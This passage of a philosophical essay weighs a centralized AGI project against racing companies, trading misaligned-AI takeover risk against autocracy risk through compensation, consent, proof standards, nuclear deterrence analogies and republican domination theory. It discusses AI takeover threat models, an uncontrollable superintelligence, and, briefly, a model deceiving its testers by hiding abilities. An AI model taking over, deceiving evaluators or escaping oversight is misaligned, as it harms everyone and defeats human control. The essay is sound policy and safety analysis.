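If a misaligned takeover killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a promise to compensate the victims would be worthless. This matters less when comparing a centralized project with racing companies, because the victims of a takeover caused by the companies could not be compensated either.

An autocracy would leave survivors and a great deal of money to compensate them, but the wrongdoer would control both the money and the courts. After their dictatorships fell, Chile and Argentina paid the families of people those regimes had killed. An autocrat whom nobody could remove might choose to pay some of his victims, but they could not claim payment as a right.

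Lawyers have long known that compensation has these limits. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that the law of civil wrongs is essentially a system of repair, so it cannot deal with injuries that nobody can repair, and the state has to regulate the risk directly. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) similarly argues that when risks arise from many people's combined activities, compensation can correct an unfair distribution of risk afterward only if the harm is reversible. Otherwise, society must make the distribution fair beforehand.

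According to the same article, it is hard to make the project fair beforehand in a world that is already unfair. Someone who is poor, or who already lives under a dictator, has less to lose from a new autocracy than a prosperous citizen of a democracy. If the founders measured the project's effects against people's present circumstances, endangering the worst-off people on Earth would seem to do the least harm. The founders could avoid this by measuring against what each person is entitled to, such as basic liberties, but then they would have to defend a theory of what people are entitled to.

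In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018), the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm considers whether it is wrong for policies to impose a risk of permanently losing a whole kind of thing, or a risk of damage greater than anyone could realistically repair. Such a limit would still allow most technological progress, because the damage from most accidents is repairable.

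Human extinction would be the loss of a whole kind of thing, and a permanent autocracy is by definition something nobody else could repair. A strict limit on irreparable harm would therefore forbid both the single project and the race between several. One could instead minimize the total chance of irreparable harm. In the example with expected deaths, that chance is 25 percent with several projects and 30 percent with one, which slightly favors the race, although a takeover would do far more irreparable harm than an autocracy.

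### Paying people in advance

If nobody could compensate the victims afterward, the founders might, before starting the project, pay everyone it would put at risk. Ferretti defends this approach for pollution in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, proposing that polluters pay a levy in advance for the benefit of everyone they expose. The money would improve exposed people's prospects, which the risk had made worse, rather than restore lost well-being, since they may not have lost any yet.

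Philosophers such as McCarthy, who hold people liable for imposing risk and not only for causing harm, have a reason to agree. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends his theory against the objection that it conflicts with central features of negligence law. A levy would also give the founders a practical reason to make the project safer, because they would have to pay more for a more dangerous one.

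Suppose a one-point increase in a person's risk of death calls for a payment of $100,000, roughly in line with the figures American regulators use. Autocracy adds six points of risk for each member of the targeted group, but the fall in takeover risk offsets five of them, so the founders would owe each member $100,000 for the remaining point. For 133 million people, that comes to about $13 trillion, more than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The true figure would probably be higher, because people demand more for each extra point as the risk grows, and because the calculation again covers only deaths.

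The founders would also have to know whom to pay. A fund for likely victims would need a list of dissidents, minorities and critics, with their addresses and bank details, and an autocrat could use that list to target them. The founders could avoid making such a list by paying everyone on Earth the same $100,000, but that would cost $800 trillion, or about seven years of world output.

**Shares in AI wealth.** Perhaps only AGI could create that much money, so the founders might give everyone a share of the project's future profits. The share would pay out only if neither disaster happened, so it would be worth nothing in the outcome it was meant to compensate people for. The probability of avoiding both disasters is 70 percent with the project, so a share worth $100,000 in advance would have to promise about $143,000. And if regulated companies would have paid similar dividends or taxes anyway,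 the share would not compensate people for centralization. The government stakes in AI companies that Trump has looked into would do even less, since they would pay the American treasury and nobody abroad.

**Guaranteed access.** The founders could instead promise everyone the use of the project's best models. According to Hayenhjelm, Robert Goodin's *Theories of Compensation* (1991) holds that the best compensation for a wrongful injury replaces a lost means to some end with an equally good means to the same end. Under a monopoly, people would lose the power to protect themselves and run their own lives. Access to advanced AI would give some of that power back, which money would not. But the project could later withdraw the access, as Hadshar and Davidson warned. Other governments could make the promise more secure by holding copies of the weights, though the weights could then be stolen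 from more places.

**Funds held by others.** The founders could deposit money with foreign banks or governments, to be released if independent trustees found that the project had seized power. If the autocrat controlled only one country, the fund could support exiles and the families of prisoners. But if he could disarm every other military power, as Forethought's scenario supposes, he could also take the money.

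A better safeguard would protect the group's members without the founders having to know who they were, as paying them would require. With a 60 percent chance of dying under the autocracy, the members break even on deaths if the project raises the chance of autocracy by 8.3 points instead of 10. Reducing the project's risk of autocracy from 15 to about 13.3 percent would therefore do as much for them as the $13 trillion. Cai holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if society could get a similar benefit with less risk, so the founders would owe the group this precaution before they owed anybody money.

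### Can payment replace consent?

A government that needs a family's land for a railroad can take it without their consent if it pays a fair price. The founders of a centralized AGI project might say that they are doing the same on a larger scale.

The analogy is limited because the family can ask a court that the railroad does not control to decide whether the price is fair, and they can keep the money and vote against the government that took their land. Under autocracy, they might lose the court, the money and the vote. The analogy is also limited because states use this power to take property, and no democracy lets the government buy a citizen's political rights at a price it sets.

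Nozick's definition suggests another way to do without consent. If a person would be just as well off with the risk and the payment as with neither, perhaps she would not mind, and so nobody needs to ask her. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, compares this to borrowing a partner's umbrella on a rainy day because the partner wouldn't mind, but she finds the inference unsafe when more is at stake. A voter who has read about only one of two candidates may prefer that one for now, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to vote on her behalf. The voter also has a right to decide when she knows enough to choose.

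A very poor person may be better off overall with food, shelter and schooling, even if the provider also exploits her. Hayenhjelm warns that a rule requiring only that victims end up no worse off would allow such exploitation. Under that rule, the founders of an AGI project could cheaply endanger much of the world's population, because many people would accept a few thousand dollars for a risk that a rich person would not take for a million.

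The philosopher Peter Railton objects that payment without consent turns compensation into "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends." Hayenhjelm illustrates the problem with a bully who keeps violating someone's rights and pays in full each time. Paying shows that the bully has decided what the violations are worth to him, not that he respects the victim's rights.

The founders could let people decline the money, but anyone who declined would face the same risk as anyone who accepted. Accepting would show only that a person preferred being in danger with $100,000 to being in danger without it. It could count as consent to the risk only if people could also choose to stop the project. A payment could then legitimately be part of a proposal that voters or their representatives were free to reject.

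Hayenhjelm concludes that compensation cannot justify imposing a risk, but that people who have already agreed to take a risk can use it to share the burden. Suppose everyone in a country has consented to nuclear power, and some of them live next to the plant. Those who live farther away can pay the neighbors for their greater exposure, and can sincerely regret that it fell on them without regretting the decision to build. Hayenhjelm adds that, for the regret to be sincere, they may have to make sure that future policies do not expose the same people again. The founders of an AGI project could give dissidents and foreigners that assurance only if somebody else could still hold the founders to it.

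## How sure must a project be that the trade reduces danger?

No AI system has ever taken control from humanity, and nobody has used AGI to become a ruler whom no one can remove, so the founders of a centralized AGI project would have no past cases from which to estimate either of the dangers they traded. They would have to rely on judgment, and many of the people who know most about the subject work for companies or governments that might gain from the project.

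Such judgments can depend on almost arbitrary choices. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains how he once arrived at a 2 percent chance of the classic catastrophe, in which an AI with the wrong goal destroys humanity. He guessed that his friends who worry about AI would consider 50 percent a sane figure and that his other friends would say 0.1 percent. Half joking, he then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The ordinary average would have been about 25 percent. Suppose a project would halve the risk of takeover and make autocracy ten percentage points more likely. If the risk of takeover starts at 2 percent, the project helps only people who think autocracy is less than a tenth as bad as a takeover. If it starts at 25 percent, the project helps anyone who thinks autocracy is less than 1.25 times as bad.

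### What a panel of experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take cost-effective precautions.

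| Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

The panel considered misalignment and concentrated power about equally dangerous. It expected precautions to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organizations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. These judgments are mild evidence against a merger, since they suggest that governments could restrain a race without one but would struggle to restrain a monopoly.

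The evidence is only mild because the experts were not estimating takeover and autocracy as defined here. "Power centralization" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Nobody asked the panel how merging the developers would change any of these risks. The precautions were also vague, so experts may have imagined different policies.

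Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralization. The averages don't show this disagreement. The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralization, 12 to 25 percent, reflects uncertainty about the average, not the full range of opinion.

The panel may also have been too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues, and specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. In an earlier tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at only about 3 percent.

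The study found that the public and AI users were most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for addressing them. If developers and governments also decide whether a merger is safe enough, the people with the most to lose from a mistake will not be the ones making that judgment.

### How much the founders would have to get right

To justify a merger, the founders need to know how much it would change each risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk itself. The table shows the highest *d* at which the project would help someone, for several possible changes in these risks.

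| Fall in takeover risk | Autocracy rises 5 points | Autocracy rises 10 points | Autocracy rises 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 points | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

If centralizing cuts the risk of takeover by 5 points rather than 10, and autocracy becomes 10 points more likely in either case, the limit on *d* falls from 1 to 0.5. Small errors can also combine. Nobody knows the four probabilities in the basic figures to within three points, but even if someone did, each change could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points, and the limit anywhere from 0.25 to 4. Some errors would cancel out, because someone who exaggerates the danger from racing companies may also exaggerate the danger from a single project.

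Uncertainty alone is not a reason to reject the project. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss can average over the possibilities. For a person whose *d* is 0.5, a ten-point rise in the risk of autocracy cancels out a five-point fall in the risk of takeover. Suppose the project would raise the risk of autocracy by ten points, and has a 60 percent chance of reducing takeover risk by ten points and a 40 percent chance of not reducing it at all. The average reduction is six points, so she gains slightly. If the two possibilities were equally likely, she would break even.

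### The Faust parameter

One could set a maximum acceptable risk instead of comparing the two arrangements. In Häggström's example, a taxi driver would save five minutes by jumping a bridge that is opening, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström would not object to a maneuver with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, because crossing a street is far more dangerous.

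It is hard to say how far above 10⁻³⁰ the limit should be. A one in a million chance that a new AI model kills everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which seems far too many for the sake of a commercial product. But philosophers disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses, so Häggström does not treat the calculation as decisive.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI their *Faust parameter*. His own is 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson thinks this risk is worth taking because humanity faces many other threats, and AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he believes the present risk is a double-digit percentage, well above any limit he would accept.

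A 2 percent limit does not cap the total risk if developers apply it to each release separately. If 2 percent is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next model and for every competitor's models. After 35 independent releases at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 percent. To keep the total below 2 percent, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

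Real releases are not independent. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, comparing human interactions to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. If 35 models all relied on the same safety method, and that method had a 2 percent chance of failing on all of them, the total risk would stay at 2 percent. But a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so a run of safe releases is limited evidence that the next will be safe.

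An advantage of centralization is that a single project might release fewer models than several competitors would, and one body could keep track of the total risk. But the risk of autocracy can accumulate too, because the project's leaders might seize power in any year that it exists. If the chance were 1 percent a year, the total chance over twenty years would be about 18 percent.

A fixed limit also doesn't help in choosing between two dangers that both exceed it. Suppose the taxi is already on the rising bridge, and the passengers have a 20 percent chance of dying if the driver brakes and a 10 percent chance if he jumps the gap. They should want him to jump, although they would never have accepted a 10 percent risk to save five minutes. The founders of an AGI project would say that they are in the same position. If they are right, they cannot use a Faust parameter of 2 percent to decide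 what to do, but they still need good evidence that going ahead with the project is less dangerous than holding back.

### Nuclear deterrence

Western governments faced a similar trade during the Cold War. Keeping nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union carried some risk of nuclear war. Giving them up might have reduced that risk but could have let the Soviet Union dominate the West. A centralized AGI project resembles disarmament in that it accepts a greater chance of domination in return for a smaller chance of destruction, while the race to build AGI is more like deterrence.

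According to Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk*, how people should respond to such dangers arguably depends on whether they have numerical probabilities, know only which outcomes are more likely, or know neither. Philosophers writing about deterrence disagreed about how much anyone knew.

Gregory Kavka argued in 1980 that people could compare the risks of nuclear deterrence and disarmament but could not put numbers on them, so they could not calculate expected utility. He also thought they should not use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because it would reject deterrence however unlikely nuclear war was. He instead proposed a *disaster avoidance principle* for choices between potential disasters of about the same order of magnitude. When someone must make such a choice and can rank the disasters only roughly by likelihood and badness, it is rational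 to choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Kavka thought Soviet domination was more likely under disarmament than nuclear war was under deterrence, and concluded that deterrence was permissible.

On the basic figures for AGI, Kavka's principle favors neither the project nor the race, because the risks of takeover and autocracy add up to 25 percent either way. If centralizing reduced takeover risk only to 15 percent, the project's total would be 30 percent and the principle would favor the race. If safeguards kept the project's risk of autocracy to 10 percent, its total would be 20 percent and the principle would favor the project. Adding the two risks sets everyone's *d* at 1, which poorly represents the view of someone who thinks autocracy is a fifth as bad as a takeover, or three times as bad.

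The principle also requires more knowledge about AGI than it first appears to. McMahan (1986) points out that nuclear policy never offered a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. Likewise, both takeover and autocracy are possible with or without a centralized AGI project. The founders might be sure that a merger would make takeover less likely and autocracy more likely, but still not know which change was larger. They could not apply Kavka's principle without at least a rough estimate of both changes.

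Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, compares disasters by their size as well as their likelihood. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If deaths are all that matter, deterrence is better only if it makes war more than fifteen times less likely, and Lackey did not believe that it did. A rule based only on the chance of disaster would ignore this difference in deaths. Applied to AGI, his reasoning supports the founders' case if a takeover would kill everyone and an autocracy would kill relatively few, though it leaves out what the survivors would suffer.

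Lackey also compares deterrence with driving. At about 20,000 deaths a year, drivers in the United States would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as a nuclear winter that killed 200 million abroad. He doubts anyone honestly believes deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe. In 1985, about two-thirds of the world's population lived in countries that did not practice nuclear deterrence, so they bore its risks without imposing comparable risks in return.

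Goodin (1995) argues in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* that no one knew enough even to compare the probabilities. A few decades without nuclear war were too short a record, and theories of international conflict contradicted one another. Experts disagreed about whether a new weapon, such as the cruise missile, would make war more or less likely. Goodin calls deterrence "playing the odds without knowing the odds." When probabilities are this unreliable, he thinks governments should try to make a disaster impossible rather than less likely, if they can tell which policies would do so. He therefore favors nuclear disarmament.

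Goodin's approach does not help the founders of an AGI project, because both disasters would remain possible with or without a merger. It better supports not building AGI at all. But a ban would make a misaligned takeover impossible only if nobody broke it, and the chance that someone would is another probability that nobody can measure.

Deterrence did not end in nuclear war, but that doesn't show it was a reasonable gamble. Weiner (2023) cites Benoît Pelopidas's argument that luck, rather than wise decisions, has prevented the use of nuclear weapons. Even if the chance of war had been 40 percent, peace would have been the more likely result. For the same reason, the lack of a global disaster caused by an AI model so far is weak evidence that releasing those models was safe.

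AGI also differs from deterrence in what happens to a country that waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two with a simple model. Let *V* be the value of a successful nuclear first strike, π its chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, *D* the cost of a nuclear war if it fails, and *I* the cost of launching it. The strike breaks even when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

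If π is 0.1, *D* is 100 and *I* is 0, the prize would have to be worth 900 to justify striking, or 1,800 if a war would be twice as bad. Fear of war therefore encourages both sides to wait, and they survive as long as they do. In the paper's model of the AGI race, a country that waits can still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival's system. The catastrophe would be equally bad whether or not the country waited, so even a much worse one would not encourage it to wait.

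This supports the founders' claim that waiting is not safe, but only if waiting has no effect on the chance of a catastrophe. A government that can stop its own companies or negotiate with its rivals can reduce that chance without building anything.

### The first atomic test

Some physicists had feared that the first atomic test, in July 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström uses the test as an example of people risking everything on an unfinished argument that it was safe. But the report he quotes, which called for further work, is from 1946. It shows that the physicists still saw gaps in the argument a year after the test, not that the project's leaders had ignored a written warning.

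In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for three years, is more sympathetic to the physicists. He thinks their calculations had shown beyond reasonable doubt that the test would not end life on Earth, and that he could have accepted the decision to go ahead. He would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and says that even a one in 1,000 chance of ending life on Earth would probably have been too high.

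Unlike the physicists, AI developers have no well-understood theory from which to calculate the risk. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Häggström quotes, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources autonomously, and added that more research was needed. It released the model anyway. GPT-4 turned out not to be capable of taking over the world, but OpenAI had based its conclusion about the model's abilities mainly on tests, which can miss abilities that a model shows only later.

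### Who has to prove what

The least demanding standard is to act on the best available estimate. Under this standard, someone whose *d* is 0.5 should support the project on the basic figures, however uncertain those figures are. Its advantage is that it treats the dangers of acting and of not acting alike.

The people about to start a project are usually the ones who estimate whether it would reduce danger, which makes the estimate less reliable. If ten governments each considered founding a project and made honest but imperfect estimates, the most optimistic government would be the most likely to go ahead. Its estimate would probably be too favorable even if the ten were right on average. Founders should therefore discount their own estimates and give extra weight to those of informed people who decided against a project.

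Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. He doubts that current safety tests can do this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model capable of deceiving its testers may hide what it can do. A project with a 10 percent risk of takeover would fail his standard, but so would the companies it replaced. A government that could enforce the standard on everyone would not need the project. If it could not, it might reasonably ask the founders to prove instead that their project was safer than what would otherwise happen.

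Saunders would require "overwhelming evidence of net benefit" from anyone who imposes a significant risk on others. The case for acting must count the costs to the rest of society, examine costs and benefits with equal rigor, and survive independent review. He ranks mathematical proof as the best evidence, followed by well-understood theory and then a safety case that scientists broadly accept and tests support. He ranks arguments that no outsider has checked near the bottom and "vibes" last.

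Much of the case for centralizing would rank low on this scale because it depends on predictions about how the Chinese government would respond, whether officials would pause a project they had founded to win a race, and whether future leaders would respect limits on their power. Laboratory tests can't settle these questions. The requirement of equal rigor also rules out studying takeover in technical detail while offering only brief reassurances about autocracy.

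Saunders suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be. On the basic figures, for someone whose *d* is 0.5, the benefit from lower takeover risk is 0.10 and the harm from higher autocracy risk is 0.05, so the benefit is only twice as large. To make it ten times as large, the founders would have to limit the rise in autocracy risk to two percentage points.

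A tenfold margin could prevent even careful developers from acting when action would help. Saunders has since said he does not endorse that margin for percentage points of existential risk, and has suggested requiring about a 95 percent chance that the action does more good than harm. That is still demanding. Suppose everyone agrees that the project would raise the risk of autocracy by ten points, and the best estimate is that it would reduce the risk of takeover by ten. To meet that standard for someone whose *d* is 0.5, the founders must be 95 percent sure that the project would reduce takeover risk by more than five points. If the errors in their estimate follow a bell curve, the standard deviation can be at most about three points. The confidence interval for the expert panel's average on power centralization was almost 13 points wide.

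### When waiting for proof is dangerous

A high standard of proof can also harm people. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* notes that slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives. If a merger would make a takeover less likely, people could die because its founders delayed it to gather more evidence.

Saunders fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, which he thinks is appropriate when a failure would be unrecoverable. This is a good reason for caution if nothing terrible will happen in the meantime, but a weaker one during a race to build AGI, because a takeover caused by a competing company would be just as unrecoverable as one caused by the project.

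The harm from delay depends on how quickly the danger builds up. Suppose the race's 20 percent risk of takeover is spread evenly over ten years, and an effective project would halve whatever risk remained when it began. If the founders started at once, the total risk would be 10 percent. If they first spent two years studying the question, people would face 4 points of risk during the study and half of the remaining 16 afterward, for a total of 12 percent. If a takeover would kill everyone, the extra two points amount to 160 million expected deaths.

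The study could still be worthwhile if the project might not work. Let *p* be the chance that it would work as described. If it does not work, it leaves the risk of takeover unchanged but still makes autocracy ten points more likely, which is as bad as five points of takeover risk for someone whose *d* is 0.5. To that person, founding the project now is worth 10*p* − 5 points. If two years of study would show for certain whether the project works, waiting is worth 3*p* points, because an effective project would still bring a net gain of three points and the founders would abandon a useless one. Waiting is therefore better when *p* is below 5/7.

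On these assumptions, the founders should be at least 71 percent sure that the project would work before going ahead without the study. If they could get the answer in six months, they should be about 91 percent sure. If the study would take five years, 50 percent would be enough, because by then an effective project would only just make up for the added risk of autocracy. If regulators could restrain the companies during the study, less risk would build up while the founders waited, so they would need to be surer before going ahead without it.

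## Is unchecked power over others wrong even if it is never abused?

Better evidence about the risks would not answer every complaint against a centralized AGI project. Even if its founders could prove that they would never abuse their power, they would still have it, and everyone else would depend on them to keep behaving well. Some philosophers think this dependence wrongs people even if nothing bad ever comes of it.

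### The kind master

Suppose a slave has a kind master. The slave chooses his own work, marries whom he likes and is never whipped, but the master could change all this tomorrow without explaining himself to anyone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, the slave is free for as long as the master chooses not to interfere.

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) defends an idea of freedom that he traces to the Roman republic. On this *republican* view, people are free only if they do not live at someone else's mercy. *Domination* means being subject to a power that can interfere at will and with impunity, whether or not it does. Pettit's 1996 definition, which *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, adds that the power must extend to choices the person is in a position to make. Someone can interfere by removing an option, making it more burdensome, lying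 about it or threatening to do any of these things.

Power over another person is domination unless that person controls how it is used, even if the holder means well. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes when he makes the man wait, but he doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms. The friend would dominate him if he kept the key because he had decided on his own that the man should drink less.

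Pettit objects most strongly to power over basic liberties, such as speaking, choosing where to live and making contracts. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A worker whose boss could fire her for her politics fails this test, even if the boss lets her say what she likes.

### Two cases of dominating risk

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, apply Pettit's idea to risk, using two cases from the *New York Times*. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, and some threw rocks or waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. In March 2020, contractors sent janitors to clean Amazon offices in San Francisco after people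 infected with the coronavirus had used them. Nobody warned the janitors, although Amazon kept its tech and finance staff informed. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup said she would have skipped her shift if she had known.

The Arizona family and the Citigroup cleaner escaped unharmed, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think they still had a complaint, because someone else decided how much danger they would live with and did not have to answer to them. Maheshwari and Nyholm intend their account to build on other accounts of wrongful risk, such as Oberdiek's, and they don't apply it to every case. For example, playing Russian roulette on a sleeping dog is wrong, but probably not because it makes the dog unfree.

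Three features mark a dominating risk: unequal power, dependence and arbitrariness. The cleaners could not have put their employers in similar danger without losing their jobs. Inequality is typical but not essential, since two drunk drivers can each put the other's life at risk. The inequality between an AGI project and the public would be extreme. If only one project had AGI, it might be able to paralyze an army or bankrupt a company, and neither could do anything comparable in return.

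The harder it is to leave a relationship, the more a person depends on it. A cleaner who may lose her income if she refuses a shift is more dependent on her employer than a swimmer is on a coach she can replace. Nobody could escape an AGI project, since a takeover or an autocracy could reach every country. People would depend on it even more if their hospitals and banks ran on its models and had no other supplier. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that the cleaners' employers were also legally responsible for keeping them safe. The founders of an AGI project would likewise both protect people against takeover and pose a danger to them.

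Power is arbitrary, in Pettit's sense, if the people subject to it do not control how its holder uses it. The self-driving car companies moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona, where the rules were looser and no law required anyone to consult the residents. An AGI project that a president founded in secret would hold equally arbitrary power. A project with a founding treaty, published rules and courts that could enforce them would hold less arbitrary power. Its founders could do more about arbitrariness than about the other two features.

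Power can also change people's behavior before anyone uses it. The kind master's slave learns to read his moods and keep him happy, which Maheshwari and Nyholm call ingratiation. Even without a threat from the project's leaders, a newspaper that relied on the project's models might drop a critical story, and a senator whose state hoped for one of its data centers might not ask for an audit.

### Why honest leaders are not enough

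Suppose the project had AI that could defeat any army, and no outsider could stop the project. It would already dominate people, even if elections continued and the press stayed free. This would not yet be autocracy, because the project's leaders would not be ruling, but only their own restraint would keep them from doing so.

Pettit distinguishes between an agent that already has power over you and the possibility that such an agent will appear. On his view, you can object to existing power however unlikely its holder is to use it, though you will worry more if abuse is likely. You should worry about a possible future master only in proportion to how likely one is to appear. A centralized AGI project would not yet have AGI when it began, so Pettit's objection would depend on the project's chance of gaining unchecked power. But Maheshwari and Nyholm's account would already apply to founding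 the project if a few people could expose everyone else to the danger without having to ask them.

Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power, but its victims need not. A secret project would therefore dominate people who had never heard of AGI. Engineers would not dominate anyone with their newest model until they discovered what it could do.

Suppose the project's leaders have a 60 percent chance of gaining power nobody can check, and a 25 percent chance of abusing that power if they gain it. The chance of autocracy is then 15 percent, as in the basic figures. The founders could reduce it by appointing more honest leaders or by making unchecked power less likely.

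| | Takeover | Autocracy | Unchecked power, never abused | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leaders, weak checks | 10% | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Honest leaders, weak checks | 10% | 1% | 59% | 30% |
| Ordinary leaders, strong checks | 10% | 5% | 15% | 70% |

If autocracy is half as bad as a takeover (*d* = 0.5), the expected loss is 0.175 in the first row, 0.105 with honest leaders (second row) and 0.125 with strong checks (third row). Honest leaders therefore look slightly better than strong checks. But they leave people with the same 60 percent chance of living under unchecked power as in the first row, while strong checks reduce it to 20 percent.

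Let *m* be how bad it is to live under unchecked power that nobody abuses. The expected loss is then 0.105 + 0.59*m* with honest leaders and 0.125 + 0.15*m* with strong checks, so strong checks are better for anyone whose *m* is above about 0.045. Many republicans would say this calculation still understates the objection, because they regard domination as an injustice and not just another loss to be added to the total.

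### Does somebody always have such power?

If the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, perhaps nobody has ever been free. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, where it takes two of them to overpower him. If one master is hostile and two are kind, the slave is safe only while both kind masters stay kind. If all three are kind, Simpson thinks the slave still depends on their goodwill and would still be wise to flatter them. Anyone who lives among other people is in much the same position, because enough of them could always gang up on him.

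Pettit cannot easily reply that a crowd has no power until it forms, because he relies on citizens' joint power to resist a government. Simpson therefore presents him with a dilemma. Either citizens can together control the state, in which case they can also crush any individual among them, or they can't, in which case the state dominates them all.

Niko Kolodny raised a similar challenge in a 2023 book. He thinks the republican view makes domination inescapable, and that people should object instead to *subordination*, or ranking as another person's inferior.

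In 2026, Pettit answered that a group that has not formed is only a possible dominator. Racist customers in a café dominate a visitor if each knows the others would back him up in abusing her, but they do not yet have that power as a group if they are unaware that they share this hostility. Pettit also compares citizens who restrain a government to a team with a limited set of ready plans, such as voting and protesting. The citizens have no joint plan for persecuting an individual, just as drivers who cooperate to avoid collisions have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

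This doesn't fully answer Simpson, because people can make new plans quickly. In one of Pettit's examples, vacationers on a beach form a human chain to save a swimmer, and a lynch mob could form just as fast. But the objection hardly helps the founders of an AGI project. A mob needs many people to join in, and each can refuse. The project's board would already exist and be making plans, and obedient AI systems could carry them out. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, but it is safer to depend on the virtue of millions of people than on that of a dozen.

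Kolodny's own view would be more lenient toward a secret project. As Pettit describes it, nobody is subordinate until the people involved notice the difference in power. A powerful person can also end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse his power. Leaders who hid their AGI from the public would therefore subordinate nobody. That conclusion seems wrong, since hiding the AGI would leave people less able to protect themselves.

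### Rival companies and misaligned AI

The founders could reply that people are already dominated. Any leading AI company may be able to train a system that could take control from humanity, and the public has little say in whether the company does so. If five companies have this power, competition does not protect anyone, because the other four cannot stop the fifth. A merger would reduce the number of people who can endanger everyone else at will.

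Rivals and a government that can shut a company down give people some protection if that company tries to rule. A merger under government control might remove both.

A misaligned AI could also be a far worse master than any human. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have uncontrolled power to interfere simply because it was so much more capable than its overseers. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by changing mandates, strengthening oversight or replacing officials, but none of these would help if the domination came from the gap in ability. The founders could therefore defend their project in republican terms, since halving the risk of AI takeover would make the form of domination that is hardest to remedy less likely.

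However, the same argument applies to a superintelligence that obeys the project's leaders. If it became so capable that they could no longer oversee it, it would dominate them too, even if it treated them kindly. A merger could not prevent this. The project would have to avoid building systems that its overseers could not control.

### Domination and survival

Non-domination cannot be all that matters. A takeover that killed everyone would leave nobody to dominate, but that would not count in the takeover's favor.

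Maheshwari and Nyholm's view requires weighing domination against other things even in everyday cases. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that this involves a little domination, which the benefits of playing can outweigh. Elsewhere they write that a risk which creates a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. The weaker claim, that benefits can outweigh domination, is easier to accept. It would be hard to argue that a government should allow near-certain extinction if creating an unchecked project were the only way to prevent it.

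On the basic figures, competition between companies does not make extinction nearly certain, so the choice is closer. Suppose the race carries a 20 percent chance that one company gains unchecked power, which it would also abuse one time in four. The chance of living under unchecked power that nobody abuses is then 15 percent with the race and 45 percent with a weakly checked project under ordinary leaders. At *d* = 0.5, the project's expected loss is 0.05 lower than the race's before counting unabused power. That advantage disappears if *m* is above 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth.

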